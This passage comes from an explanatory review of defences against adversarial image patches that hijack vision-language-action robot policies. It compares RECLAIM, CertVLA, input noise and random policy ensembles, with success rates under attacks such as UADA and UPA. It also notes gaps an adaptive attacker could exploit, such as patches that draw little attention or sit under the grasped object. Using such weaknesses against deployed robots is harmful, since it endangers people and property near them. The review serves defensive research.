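RECLAIM, by Zhu and colleagues, works without changing the policy's weights. It searches the image for regions that keep drawing the encoder's attention and aren't explained by the position of the robot's arm. It tries several ways of hiding each region, such as blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings, and selects for those that draw attention away from the region and make the policy more certain of its action. It normally keeps the chosen way of hiding a region for 20 steps before searching again. When it searched at every step, OpenVLA's success rate under attack was only 4%.

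| Patch | OpenVLA's success rate | With RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 67.5% |
| Plain grey | 67.9% | 59.2% |
| UADA | 0% | 52.9% |
| EDPA | 3.3% | 53.75% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 54.6% |
| UPA | 8.75% | 38.3% |

These are large gains, but the defence sometimes hides things the robot needs. On the Long suite, it lowered success by 25 points when the patch was plain grey. It also raised the average time per action from 0.27 to 0.55 seconds. Most of the extra time comes at every twentieth step, when the search takes almost six seconds, which is too long for tasks like picking parcels off a moving conveyor belt.

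How well the defence works may also depend on the policy. Under UADA, NORA, another VLA, succeeded 37% of the time without the defence and 40% with it. It succeeded 61% of the time when there was no patch.

Zhu and colleagues don't say which model they used to make the patches, so their test doesn't show how RECLAIM performs against transfer attacks. They also didn't test an attacker who knew about RECLAIM. Such an attacker could look for a patch that disrupts actions without attracting much attention. Zhu and colleagues put their patches in the background, but an attacker could put one under the object the robot has to grasp, and RECLAIM might then hide part of the object along with the patch.

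### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that gives a guarantee against any patch up to a chosen size. It uses a set of masks, each covering part of the image, so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. The policy chooses an action with one mask in place, then chooses again with each possible second mask added. CertVLA certifies the first action only if all the later ones are close to it.

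For example, the policy might move its hand 0.5 to the right with the first mask, and 0.48, 0.52 and −0.3 when each of three second masks is added. The second mask that gave −0.3 might be the one that hides the patch, so CertVLA rejects the action and tries another first mask. If the three results had been 0.48, 0.52 and 0.47, one of them would have to come from an image without the patch, so the certified action would be close to what the policy does when the patch is hidden.

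This reasoning doesn't depend on how the attacker made the patch, so it covers transferred, query and white-box attacks, and attackers who know exactly how the defence works. But it guarantees only that the action is consistent, and the robot can still fail if the masks hide something it needs to see. If no action passes, CertVLA uses the best candidate it has found, without a guarantee. The guarantee also requires the patch to stay within the size limit in each camera's image, which may be difficult when a wrist camera moves close to the patch.

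The method may also be slow. With nine masks, the policy may have to choose an action up to 91 times for one decision: once without a mask, 9 times with one mask and 81 times with two. At OpenVLA's 0.27 seconds per action, that would take about 24 seconds, though CertVLA stops early when an action passes. Lu and colleagues use clean runs to set the tolerance so that the defence rejects no more than a chosen share of normal episodes. A looser tolerance rejects fewer episodes but lets the certified action differ more from the one the policy would choose without the patch.

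### Adding noise or using several policies

An operator could add random noise to each image to try to disrupt the attacker's pattern. Han and colleagues tested this on DURA, along with image compression and reducing the number of brightness levels. With noise or fewer brightness levels, the failure rate stayed between 98% and 100%. Even very strong compression lowered it only to 90% on OpenVLA and left it at 100% on π0-FAST. The attacks weren't adapted to these defences, so an attacker who knew about the defences might do better. The tests didn't use patches made on an unrelated surrogate or measure how much the defences affected normal performance.

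Choosing at random between several policies would hide which one is in use. This should help most when attacks transfer poorly, but Liu and colleagues' patch harmed all four policies they hadn't inspected. If a robot picked one of those four at random for each attempt and used it throughout, it would succeed about 39% of the time with the optimised patch under the object, compared with about 86% with a random patch. This estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt. Without a patch, the robot's success rate would be the average of the four policies' rates, so including a weak policy would lower it.

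EU law may come to require testing for such attacks. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the start dates for high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some types of system and 2 August 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). It also changed the EU's machinery rules, so Article 15 may not apply directly to a robot sold as machinery.
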